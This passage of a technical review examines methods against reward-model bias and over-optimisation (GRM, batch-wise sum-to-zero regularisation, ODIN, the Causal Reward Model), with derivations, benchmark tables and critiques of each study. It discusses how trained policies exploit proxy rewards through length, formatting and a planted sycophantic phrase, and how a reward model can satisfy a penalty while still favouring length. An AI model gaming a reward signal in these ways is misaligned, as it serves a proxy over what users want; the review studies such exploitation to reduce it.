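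With more data, the baseline overtakes the frozen model on HHH-Alignment, by 70.3% to 68.6% at 40,000 pairs and by 73.4% to 66.4% at 400,000, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison mixes two effects, since training the backbone can distort useful features but also lets the model form features it lacked. A cleaner test, which their baselines don't include, would train the head alone first and then unfreeze the backbone, so that the head was no longer random when the hidden states began to change.

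### Two heads on one hidden state

GRM keeps the original output layer, the language-model head, and adds a reward head beside it:

```
prompt + response --> backbone --> hidden states --> reward head --> score

|

+--> language-model head --> next-token probabilities
```

The training loss combines the two tasks:

Loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text-generation loss

The default α is 0.01. Both losses change the backbone, so training now penalises updates that help to predict the preference labels but damage text generation. The method needs no extra data or reward models, and after training the reward head can score responses without the language-model head.

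Yang and colleagues tried three text-generation losses. Write π for the probability that the language-model head gives to a response, and π_ref for the probability under the original model:

DPO: −ln σ(β ln [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β ln [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

DPO without a reference: −ln σ(β ln [π(chosen)/π(rejected)])

SFT: −ln σ(β ln π(chosen))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model, which means keeping the original in memory as well. The second version avoids this extra memory use. The third resembles supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and only makes the chosen response more probable.

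With β at its default of 0.1, the SFT version differs from the ordinary SFT loss, −ln π(chosen), mostly in scale. For a response with a log-probability of −200, the ordinary loss is 200 and GRM's version is 20. GRM's default therefore amounts to an ordinary SFT loss with a weight of about 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

This probably explains one of the paper's side experiments, in which the regulariser helped only within a fairly narrow range of weights. With 40,000 training pairs, GRM with the ordinary loss scored 80.7% on HHH-Alignment at a weight of 0.001, close to the default version's 78.7%. At a weight of 0.005 it scored 72.4%, only two points above the baseline.

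*Would I Lie To You?* (2024) describes a similar design from the same period, with a reward head on a language model's hidden states and a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The purpose is different because the same model both writes and scores the responses, and the penalty preserves its ability to write them.

### Deriving the regulariser from an adversarial policy

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the text-generation loss. They imagine training the reward model against a policy that looks for the highest score it can get:

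minimise over r: reward loss + γ · max over π of J(r, π)

J(r, π) = average r(x, y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ reference)

This objective penalises a reward model if it lets a policy get high scores easily. The derivation turns the penalty into a familiar loss.

1. As described earlier, the best policy for a given reward reweights the reference: π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.
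2. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β ln [π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).
3. Substituting step 2 into J cancels everything except the last term, so the adversary's best result is the average of β ln Z(x) over prompts.
4. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so step 2 gives the same value of β ln Z(x) whichever response y one puts into it. One can therefore average over any distribution of responses. Yang and colleagues use a "calibration policy", a fixed distribution under which the average reward is zero. The reward term vanishes and leaves −β times the average of ln [π\*/π_ref].
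5. The reference is fixed, so minimising this quantity means raising the probability that π\* gives to the calibration policy's responses. If those responses are the chosen ones in the dataset, the result is an SFT loss with weight γβ.
6. The reward loss can be split into shares of 1 − α and α. Writing the second share in terms of step 2 makes Z(x) cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt, and what remains is the DPO loss.

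The full objective is then

(1 − α) · reward loss + α · DPO loss of π\* + γβ · SFT loss of π\*

At this stage the DPO term is just the reward loss in another notation, and only the SFT term comes from the adversary. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why the SFT version works better in practice.

When the chosen responses are the calibration set, the adversarial penalty on each pair is β ln Z(x) − r(x, chosen), ignoring the fixed reference terms. The term β ln Z(x) is a soft maximum of the scores of everything the reference model might write, so the penalty is large when some other response scores far above the chosen one. The length-only reward model from earlier, trained on responses of 100 and 200 words, adds 0.85 points per 100 words, so it gives a 2,000-word draft a score of 17. If the reference model writes such a draft once in a thousand attempts and otherwise writes 100 or 200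 words equally often, then with β = 1, ln Z is about 10.1 and the penalty for a pair with a 200-word chosen response is 8.4.

A reward model that stops rewarding length beyond 200 words fits the training pairs equally well and has a penalty of about −0.3. The exact objective would strongly favour this second model, which still scores a 200-word response higher than a 100-word one. The objective would therefore limit how far the reward model extrapolates a spurious feature, but it would not remove the feature.

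### Where the method departs from the theory

GRM departs from this derivation in two places. Step 4 requires the calibration responses to have an average reward of zero, and Yang and colleagues then use the chosen responses as the calibration responses. Reward scores have an arbitrary offset, so one could impose this condition, but the GRM loss doesn't. The SFT term therefore measures the adversary's best result minus the average score of the chosen responses, which differs from the quantity in the original objective.

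The second departure matters more, because in the theory the reward determines π\* completely. GRM replaces π\* with a language-model head that has its own weights and shares only the hidden states with the reward head. The reward head could keep adding 0.85 points per 100 words without limit while the language-model head kept producing text of ordinary length, and the GRM loss would not penalise the score of the 2,000-word draft. Yang and colleagues don't require the reward to determine the language-model head because computing Z(x) means summing over the responses a model could write.

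They did test a variant that keeps only the reward model and leaves out Z(x), so it only encourages high scores for chosen responses. With 400,000 pairs, it scored 75.0% on HHH-Alignment, against 73.4% for the baseline. With 40,000, it scored 70.0% against 70.3%. But Z(x) penalises high scores for other responses, so we can learn little about the exact objective from this result.

A language model trained by DPO stays tied to the original model, because its implicit reward is a multiple of ln [π/π_ref]. Liu and colleagues trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same four preference datasets and compared them on RM-Bench. The DPO models were between 2.0 and 5.3 points more accurate on average. Without the reference model in the calculation, they were less accurate than the ordinary ones on all four datasets. Comparing a response's probability with its probability under the original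 model therefore seems to be informative, although these averages don't show whether it reduces reliance on style.

### Accuracy with less and more data

The main experiments use gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. Yang and colleagues trained every version with LoRA, which learns small additions to the weights instead of changing the weights themselves. LoRA may already limit feature distortion, so the baselines could have had some protection too.

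| Reward model | Unified-Feedback, 40K pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K | Unified-Feedback, 400K pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| GRM, DPO | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 73.8% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 71.4% | 76.6% | 72.1% | 73.9% | 79.7% | 73.0% |
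| GRM, SFT | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| GRM, pretraining text | 70.8% | 74.5% | 72.9% | 73.0% | 79.2% | 74.3% |

GRM's advantage over the baseline is largest on HHH-Alignment, at 6.4 points with 400,000 pairs and 8.4 points with 40,000. On data like the training set, it gains between one and three points. GRM with 40,000 pairs beats the baseline with 400,000 on both out-of-distribution sets. With plenty of data, an average of three reward models does nearly as well as GRM, and slightly better than GRM's SFT version on MT-Bench, but it requires three training runs.

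In the version in the last row, the language-model head learned from web pages, books and papers instead of the chosen responses. These texts have no connection with the preference data, so the adversarial derivation doesn't apply to them. This version still matched standard GRM with 400,000 pairs and kept half of the gain on HHH-Alignment with 40,000. Much of GRM's benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the pretrained features, as the original diagnosis suggests. The rest may come from adapting the text generation to the kind of prompts and responses in the preference data.

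The RewardBench results depend on the reward head. The default head has two layers, but Yang and colleagues also tested the usual single linear layer, with α reduced to 0.001.

| Base model and training pairs | Baseline | Ensemble | GRM, linear head | GRM, two-layer head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2B, 40K | 64.5% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 66.8% |
| gemma-2B, 400K | 68.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 40K | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.3% | 78.4% |
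| Mistral-7B, 400K | 76.3% | 76.6% | 79.5% | 77.6% |

The ten-point gain for Mistral-7B with 40,000 pairs is the largest but very uneven. With the linear head, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5% on the reasoning questions, but only from 50.7% to 52.4% on the hard chat questions. Reasoning accounts for about three fifths of the improvement in the average.

In their largest test, Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a public dataset of roughly 700,000 pairs. The resulting GRM scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for FsfairX, which has the same base model and training data. The largest gain was again in reasoning, where GRM scored 92.3% and FsfairX scored 86.4%. FsfairX was trained separately, so other settings may have contributed to the difference.

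### Optimising a policy against GRM

Yang and colleagues tested for over-optimisation using the gold-reward design. They had a 7-billion-parameter gold model label 20,000 pairs, trained proxy reward models on those labels, and used gemma-2B-it as the policy. In the best-of-n test, n went up to 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5. The gold score of some baselines levelled off or fell once the divergence passed 4, though their proxy scores kept rising. With 7B proxies, the responses GRM selected reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the baseline.

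The PPO test was harsher because it had no KL penalty. The baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training, while GRM's rose along with its proxy score. GPT-4o also compared the resulting policies on 100 prompts. It preferred the policy trained against GRM in 68% of cases for the 2B reward models and 73% for the 7B ones, and the baseline's policy in 27% and 21% respectively. The researchers randomised the order of the answers but describe no control for length.

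One of the paper's examples shows why that matters. A user asks how to get a simple kite into the air. The policy trained against the baseline tells the user to research wind conditions, and a policy trained against the lowest score in an ensemble repeats nonsense words. The policy trained against GRM writes a guide with bold headings, numbered stages and a list of tips. This is clearly the best of these answers, but its style is one that reward models tend to over-reward.

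In a third test, the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels at random. GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and didn't decline markedly, while most of the other models over-optimised more severely than before. Like the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, this test used random noise, which can't represent a systematic bias among raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic noise may not reflect real labelling errors.

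The gold model also limits what these tests can show. Yang and colleagues used a gold model trained on all of Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the proxies' prompts and responses, so any bias in that dataset can carry over into the gold model's scores. Its name indicates that it is built on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base model of the 7B proxies. A method that preserves Mistral's features could agree with this gold model partly because they share a base model, which may have contributed to GRM's larger lead at 7B.

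### Testing the claim about spurious features

Yang and colleagues say that the text-generation loss helps prevent overfitting to spurious features. Their main experiments measure accuracy on new data and resistance to over-optimisation, but neither measure isolates the effect of length or formatting. Liu and colleagues later tested released GRM models on RM-Bench, the benchmark that sets style against correctness.

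| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% | 67.0% |
| GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg | 83.5% | 72.7% | 48.6% | 68.2% |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-Unified-Feedback | 87.1% | 67.3% | 35.3% | 63.2% |

The second model appears to be the 8B GRM from the paper, which makes FsfairX the natural comparison. GRM gains 5.3 points when style favours the wrong answer and loses 3.0 when style favours the right one. The gap between Easy and Hard falls from 43 points to 35, so GRM relies on style somewhat less. It also gains 1.4 points on the Normal pairs, where the styles match, so the change is more than a shift of weight against elaborate answers. Even so, the GRM model is still below chance on the Hard pairs. Two other released 8B versions scored 48.4% and 45.1% there. (These FsfairX figures are not comparable with the higher ones from Shinoda and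 colleagues quoted earlier.)

One would expect a modest improvement, because the features that a text-generation loss preserves include length and tone. The loss gives the reward head more features to use, but doesn't teach it to ignore length.

The third model in the table has the same name as the gold model used to measure quality in the over-optimisation experiments. If they are the same, the gold model scores the wrong answer higher in nearly two thirds of the cases where that answer is more elaborate. A policy could then raise its gold score partly by writing longer, more heavily formatted responses. GRM's rising gold scores would still show that it resists the outright collapse seen with some baselines, but not that it avoids rewarding style.

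### An attempt to reproduce the gains

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), by another group, proposes training on preference pairs and separate quality ratings together, and tests GRM as a comparison with regularisation weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. GRM's performance varied between about 45 and 65 and stayed below a plain reward model's throughout. The paper attributes this to a conflict between predicting the next token and scoring responses.

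Most of these weights are far above the recommended one, and Yang and colleagues found that a weight of 0.1 gave poor out-of-distribution accuracy. The lowest weight, 0.01, is GRM's default for the scaled version of the SFT loss, but it would be about ten times too strong with the ordinary loss. If the later experiments used the ordinary loss, every weight tested was too high, and the two sets of results may not conflict. Either way, a developer who adopts GRM would need to tune the weight carefully.

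### Regularising the scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, locate the problem in the size of the hidden states. With a linear head, the score is

r(x, y) = ‖w‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ · cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between the head's weight vector and the hidden state. They found that ‖w‖ stays close to 1 during training, so the model has to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses by changing the hidden states. As it does so, the difference between the two hidden states grows, and so does its variation from pair to pair. Their hypothesis is that this growing spread causes over-optimisation, in the same way that very large outputs make an ordinary classifier overconfident.

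Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

Loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (average score in the batch)²

Differentiating the BSR penalty as printed shows that it pulls every response in a batch equally, in proportion to the batch's average score. Hong and colleagues say that it pulls back each response in proportion to its own score and so restrains outliers, but a pair with scores of +10 and −10 adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty does restrain variation in the average score from one prompt to another, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain. The measured spread of hidden-state norms did fall under BSR, but the reason is less clear than Hong and colleagues suggest.

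In the first experiments, an existing reward model called ArmoRM supplied the gold preferences. The researchers tested on new prompts, on responses from new language models, and on both together. Responses from new language models caused more difficulty than new prompts. For one ordinary reward model, the rank correlation with the gold ranking on new prompts fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses also came from unfamiliar models. BSR agreed best with the gold model in every setting. A loss that widens the score gaps further did worse than the standard loss, which supports the hypothesis, but a loss that removes the size of the scores altogether also did worse. Hong and colleagues conclude that the size of the hidden state carries some useful information.

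They also measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions that the data occupy. For an ordinary 8B reward model, it was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. With BSR, the two figures were 33.5 and 33.6. Ordinary training had compressed familiar responses into fewer directions than new ones. This is a measurement of the hidden states themselves, so it comes closer to observing feature distortion than comparing accuracies does.

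RM-Bench also provides a test of style:

| Weight λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 87.4% | 74.3% | 47.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 73.5% | 52.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

As λ increases, the model relies less on style. Hard accuracy rises, but overall accuracy stays flat and accuracy on pairs with matching styles falls slightly. These results don't support Hong and colleagues' view that the rise in Hard accuracy reflects an ability to capture subtle differences between responses. The model with λ = 0 is a public checkpoint and the others are the researchers' own, but differences in training probably don't explain the trend, because the smallest nonzero λ gives almost the same results as the checkpoint.

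Less reliance on style can still be useful. Hong and colleagues trained a small policy against the public checkpoint and another against the model with λ = 0.001. The second policy's responses were 39% shorter and at least as good on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers and a correction removes the effect of length. Its win rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the first policy. The "7% increase" in the paper's abstract is this difference in relative terms.

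Hong and colleagues mention GRM only as related work and don't include it as a baseline, so their results don't show which of the two regularisers works better. On RM-Bench, both lowered accuracy on the Easy pairs and raised it on the Hard ones, with different base models and training data. Neither method uses any information about style, and neither paper explains why the reward model should rely on style less.

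*reWordBench* adds a regulariser that does contain such information. It trains the reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase, on the assumption that wording alone should not matter. On the hard chat questions of RewardBench, this roughly halved the accuracy lost when the test responses were transformed, and it also helped with transformations other than paraphrasing. In alignment experiments, outputs obtained with the regularised model won up to 59% of comparisons against those from a standard reward model.

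## Penalising dependence on a named feature: ODIN and the Causal Reward Model

ODIN and the Causal Reward Model (CRM) require the designer to name a spurious feature, such as length, whereas GRM and BSR do not. ODIN gives length its own reward head and then discards that head. CRM penalises differences between the scores of shorter and longer responses.

### ODIN: a separate head for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, attach two linear reward heads to the same hidden state. One produces a quality score q and the other a length score ℓ. During reward training the two scores add up, so the ranking loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on their sum:

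Ranking loss = −ln σ([q(chosen) + ℓ(chosen)] − [q(rejected) + ℓ(rejected)])

Two further terms keep the heads apart:

Length loss = |correlation of q with length| − correlation of ℓ with length

Orthogonality loss = |w_q · w_ℓ|

The length loss pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards a correlation of 1. The orthogonality loss keeps the weight vectors of the two heads at right angles. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both terms, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights. If raters favour long answers, the length head can account for those choices instead of the quality head. The policy then trains on the quality score alone.

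The experiments used Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and about 22,000 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The chosen response was the longer one in 66% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Accuracy, longer response chosen | Accuracy, shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.45 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, length loss only | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
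| ODIN, both losses | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation disappears, and accuracy falls by less than one point. To test the effect on policies, Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and had GPT-4 compare their answers with Vicuna's. They plotted each policy's score against its average length and compared the Pareto fronts, meaning the best score each method reached at each length. From 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward model's, even though the ordinary runs included an explicit length penalty and a larger search over settings. Eight students also rated answers from policies with similar average lengths, using 60 prompts per comparison, and preferred the ODIN policies in every comparison.

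The last two columns of the table suggest that length still affected the quality head. Given that the raters ranked the longer response first in 66% of the test pairs, these columns imply that the quality head did so in about 73%. The baseline did so in 78%.

A reward model can prefer the longer answer to each prompt even when the correlation between reward and length is near zero. The correlation pools responses to all prompts, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt. The model can therefore cancel the overall correlation by giving lower scores to every response to prompts that call for long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that such prompt-wide shifts change the measured dependence on a feature but not the best policy under a KL penalty. A policy trained with ODIN could therefore still earn more reward by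 writing longer answers.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Correlation also detects only linear relationships. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 words score 1, 0 and 1, the correlation between score and length is zero, even though length completely determines the score. The CRM of Wang and colleagues uses a stricter measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions.

Suppose that one group contains the scores of short responses and the other those of long responses. MMD finds the function of the score whose average differs most between the two groups, within a class of functions that a kernel k defines. The kernel measures how similar two scores are, and the squared discrepancy is

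MMD² = average k(short, short′) + average k(long, long′) − 2 · average k(short, long)

With the linear kernel, k(a, b) = ab, this reduces to the squared difference between the two means. Take two short responses with scores of 0 and 1 and two long ones with scores of 1 and 2:

average of short scores = 0.5

average of long scores = 1.5

MMD² = (1.5 − 0.5)² = 1

A linear kernel cannot detect a difference between two score distributions with the same mean. If both short responses score 1 and the long ones score 0 and 2, the linear discrepancy is zero. A Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), gives 0.35 because it is also sensitive to the spread of the scores. For the original four scores it gives 0.43.

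Length takes many values, so Wang and colleagues sort responses into M bins by length and add up the discrepancies between all pairs of bins. The full loss is

Loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · sum over pairs of bins of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other)

With few bins, the model can still reward length within each bin without being penalised. Adding bins leaves fewer responses in each, which makes the estimates noisier. In the length experiment, a batch of 128 pairs spread over 30 bins puts between eight and nine responses in each. If each GPU computes the penalty on its own 16 pairs, each bin has about one response. Going from 10 bins to 30 also raises the number of bin pairs from 45 to 435, so the same λ gives a much stronger penalty.

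### Ways to satisfy the penalty without ignoring length

A model can reduce the penalty to zero and still prefer longer answers. In the four-score example, the two short responses could be answers of 50 and 100 words to a factual question, and the two long ones could be essays of 300 and 400 words answering a second prompt. The model scores the longer answer to each prompt one point higher. Subtracting one point from both essays makes the score distributions of the two bins identical, so the discrepancy falls to zero. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change, because the longer answer to each prompt still scores one point higher.

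Shrinking the scores also lowers the penalty. Halving all four scores reduces the linear discrepancy from 1 to 0.25 without changing any ranking, although the Bradley–Terry loss counteracts this here. A policy trained on halved scores behaves as if the KL penalty were twice as strong, so it stays closer to its starting point for reasons unrelated to length. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that papers on bias correction report the scale of the scores before and after the correction.

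The paper is inconsistent about what the penalty applies to. The text defines f(T) as the latent representation of the prompt and response and describes comparing its distribution across bins, but the printed loss compares distributions of the reward, and the next sentence also refers to reward predictions. Penalising the representation would remove length information from the hidden state, so no reward head could use it, whereas penalising the reward constrains only a single number, and the hidden state could still encode length.

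### Why independence is not invariance

The penalty enforces statistical independence, but the aim is counterfactual invariance, under which a response would keep its score if only its length changed. Wang and colleagues connect the two with a causal diagram, which in simplified form is:

```
length --> content that length affects --> label
length --------------------------------> label
other content -------------------------> label
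```

The second arrow represents raters who favour long answers. An invariant reward model can use only the other content, which in this diagram has no connection with length except through the label. Its scores must therefore be independent of length. (At this step the paper names the wrong component of the response as the independent one, but the conclusion follows from the diagram.)

The reverse does not hold, and Wang and colleagues call independence "merely a necessary condition". Suppose half the prompts are factual and half creative, with short and long responses equally common for both. A reward model gives long factual answers and short creative ones a score of 1, and all other responses 0. Half the short responses and half the long ones score 1, so the discrepancy is zero with any kernel. But changing the length of any response changes its score, and a policy would learn to write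 long factual answers and short creative ones.

A penalty on the hidden state would probably catch this case, but the loss as printed would not. The hidden state almost certainly encodes whether a prompt is factual, and the length can be inferred from that together with the score.

Veitch and colleagues attribute the gap between independence and invariance to the difference between populations and individual examples, because a score can have the same distribution at every length even though changing each response's length would change its score. They regard this as a basic limit of observational data, but hope that enforcing independence will still bring a model close to invariance.

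Whether invariance to length requires independence from length depends on the causal diagram. If longer responses merely tend to be more informative, a reward model that scores only informativeness is invariant to length, because padding a response doesn't change its score. Its scores still correlate with length, however, so the CRM penalty applies even though the model is behaving correctly.

### Separate penalties for chosen and rejected responses

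Wang and colleagues also test a conditional variant, which applies the MMD penalty within the chosen and rejected groups of responses separately. They justify it by saying that the practical concern is usually whether a model can generate the chosen responses. Veitch and colleagues base the choice of penalty on causal structure. Under their theorem, the unconditional penalty is right when a hidden common cause links the feature to the label, and the conditional one when the label influences the text or when data collection selected for certain combinations of label and feature.

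In the dataset from the beginning, raters chose the longer of two responses in 70% of pairs. Suppose the better response in each pair has a quality of 1 and the worse one 0, and a reward model scores each response by its quality, plus a constant if the response is long. With a linear kernel, we can calculate which constant makes each penalty zero.

| Why raters chose the longer response in 70% of pairs | Constant under the unconditional penalty | Constant under the conditional penalty |
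|---|---|---|
| It was better in 70% of pairs | −0.40 | 0 |
| It was better in 50% of pairs, and raters were biased towards length | 0 | +0.29 |

In the first row, long responses have an average quality of 0.7 and short ones 0.3. The unconditional penalty is zero only if the model subtracts 0.4 from the score of every long response. This biases the model against length, so it rejects a longer answer whenever that answer's quality advantage is below 0.4. The conditional penalty avoids this bias because every chosen response has a quality of 1 and every rejected one has 0, whatever their lengths.

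The second row shows a hypothetical case in which raters always chose the long response when it was better, and also in 40% of the pairs where the short one was better. Every short response they chose was therefore better than the long one, but the long responses they chose have an average quality of only 0.71. To equalise the two averages, the conditional penalty requires a bonus of 0.29 for long responses, which preserves part of the raters' bias.

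Raters choose the longer response equally often in both rows, so a designer can't tell from the labels which penalty to use. Besides naming the feature, the designer has to know why it correlates with the labels.

ODIN also applies its length loss to chosen and rejected responses separately, without discussing the choice. This may be another reason its quality head still favoured longer answers.

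### Sycophancy: a planted phrase

For the first of four experiments, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of questions in which the user suggests an answer but expresses doubt about it. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the start of the rejected one in the other 20%. Starting from Llama-3-8B, they trained reward models on these pairs, then used PPO to train policies against the reward models. They then drew 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

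| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 responses contain the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| CRM, unconditional | 62.64% |
| CRM, conditional | 19.78% |

These averages over three PPO runs show a large change, but the measure is very sensitive near its upper end. If every prompt had the same chance of producing the phrase, 92.67% would correspond to 99.8% of individual responses containing it, and 19.78% to 96.8%. Prompts surely differ, so the true fall may be much larger. For example, the conditional policy might use the phrase on every attempt for a fifth of the prompts and rarely for the others. The share of all responses that contain the phrase would have shown how large the fall was.

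The user's suggestion in these prompts is always correct, so "Yes, you are right." is always true. The experiment shows that CRM makes a policy less likely to use a fixed opening phrase that the researchers planted, but it provides no evidence that CRM reduces agreement with false claims. It isn't even clear that removing the phrase helps a user who is right but unsure. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses a more relevant test, which checks whether the reward model favours responses that are flattering but wrong. It leaves CRM out of the comparison because CRM isn't open-source.

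The researchers attached the phrase according to the label, so the conditional penalty is the right one here. An ideal reward model that ignored the phrase would give an average of 0.8 to responses with it and 0.2 to those without, and the unconditional penalty would push the model to lower its scores for responses containing the phrase. The unconditional variant would therefore be expected to reduce the phrase's influence more, but it reduced it less. The researchers tried coefficients from 0 to 10 for both variants, so the two may have ended up with penalties of different strength.

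### Length: a frontier of win rates

The length experiment used the AlpacaFarm preference data and again Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 10, 20 or 30 bins and five values of λ from 0.1 to 100, then trained policies against each with four KL weights, giving 60 runs. The baseline was 56 runs with different KL weights, learning rates and explicit length penalties. As in ODIN, they plotted win score against length. Both CRM variants had a higher average curve than the baseline, and Wang and colleagues also report an advantage on the Pareto front.

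Wang and colleagues present these results only as plots, with no table of win rates or lengths. The two sets contain similar numbers of runs, but the CRM runs draw on 15 reward models, whereas the baseline runs appear to share one. This variety helps CRM because the front keeps the best run at each length. The baseline also doesn't include ODIN, which they discuss as earlier work on the same bias, so the experiment doesn't show whether matching whole distributions works better than removing the correlation.

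Another plot ranks 50 responses per prompt by reward and shows their average length at each rank. Shorter responses rank higher as λ increases, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a reduction in length bias. A large enough λ could also create a bias against length, as Fein and colleagues found in recent reward models and as the −0.40 in the table above would.

### Concept bias: less bias, and sometimes less accuracy

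The third experiment turns sentiment classification into a preference task. The prompt contains a review from Yelp, IMDB or Amazon, the chosen response is its correct label, "positive" or "negative", and the rejected response is the other label. The researchers filtered the data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. A model could then learn to answer "positive" whenever a review mentions food. The bias measure is above zero if a policy tends to answer "positive" when the concept is present, and below zero if it tends to answer "negative". The table gives the average over the three concepts in each dataset, ignoring the sign of the bias.

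| Dataset | Reward model | Accuracy, concept present | Accuracy, concept absent | Size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Ordinary | 70.1% | 69.0% | 13.9 |
| | Conditional | 98.6% | 98.1% | 0.6 |
| | Unconditional | 97.7% | 97.2% | 3.8 |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 73.9% | 74.4% | 18.2 |
| | Conditional | 57.6% | 60.6% | 6.2 |
| | Unconditional | 88.0% | 87.9% | 11.7 |
| Amazon | Ordinary | 67.0% | 59.5% | 9.9 |
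| | Conditional | 82.4% | 84.2% | 1.8 |
| | Unconditional | 65.3% | 58.3% | 2.3 |

Both variants reduced the bias for all nine concepts, and the conditional one reduced it further for eight of them. But on IMDB, the conditional variant made the policy much less accurate. For reviews that mention music, accuracy fell from 73.98% to 55.73%, where guessing would score 50%. A policy that guessed would have no concept bias, so the low bias figures on IMDB are partly due to the policy's low accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between removing bias and keeping accuracy, and leave its causes to future work.

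The gains on Yelp are also hard to interpret. With the conditional variant, accuracy for the concept "price" rises from 59% to 97% on reviews that don't mention price. This gain is far larger than one would expect from removing a shortcut, so the ordinary reward model probably had some other problem. The unconditional results on Amazon are the clearest evidence of debiasing, because the bias falls by three quarters while accuracy barely changes.

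The conditional variant should do better here. The concept appears in the review, which is part of the prompt, so both responses in a pair fall into the same bin. If a reward model always gives 1 to "positive" for reviews with the concept and 1 to "negative" for reviews without it, both bins contain equal numbers of ones and zeros. The unconditional penalty on the reward is therefore zero for the shortcut the experiment is about. The conditional penalty detects the shortcut because the chosen label for a negative review that mentions the concept scores 0. But the unconditional variant did reduce the bias, which the printed loss doesn't explain. Perhaps the code penalises the hidden state, as the text describes.

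### Discrimination: 60 demographic bins

For the last experiment, the researchers selected 35,567 examples containing demographic keywords from Anthropic's dialogue dataset and sorted them into 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups. They tested the policies on Anthropic's Discrim-eval questions, which ask for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. The explicit questions state the person's age, gender and race. The implicit ones state the age and give a name that suggests gender and race. The table shows how strongly each attribute affects the decision, and lower values mean less discrimination.

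| Model | Explicit, average | Implicit, gender | Implicit, race | Implicit, age | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.007 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.121 |
| CRM, conditional | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| CRM, unconditional | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.058 |

The overall average fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional variant and to 0.058 with the unconditional one. Much of the improvement came from age in the implicit questions. With the conditional variant, the gender coefficient rose from 0.181 to 0.264, and with both variants the explicit age coefficient rose from 0.007 to 0.018. The table has no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. The penalty had little effect on the win rate when GPT-4o judged general answers.

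The keywords also show that the penalty depends heavily on how well the named feature is measured. The list includes "old", "kid", "white" and "black", which often describe something other than a person's age or race. It groups "gay" and "lesbian" with "non-binary", and "middle eastern" with "white". The penalty makes the scores independent of these categories, whether or not they match the ones that matter for discrimination.

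### The limits of naming a feature

Wang and colleagues say that CRM addresses a broad range of spurious correlations, whereas ODIN addresses only one. CRM can be applied to any feature that can be measured and sorted into bins. But each experiment trained a separate reward model for one bias, and none shows a single model that resists length, sycophancy and concept bias at once. Combining features also multiplies the number of bins. The 60 demographic bins already form 1,770 pairs, and crossing them with ten length bins would make 600 bins.

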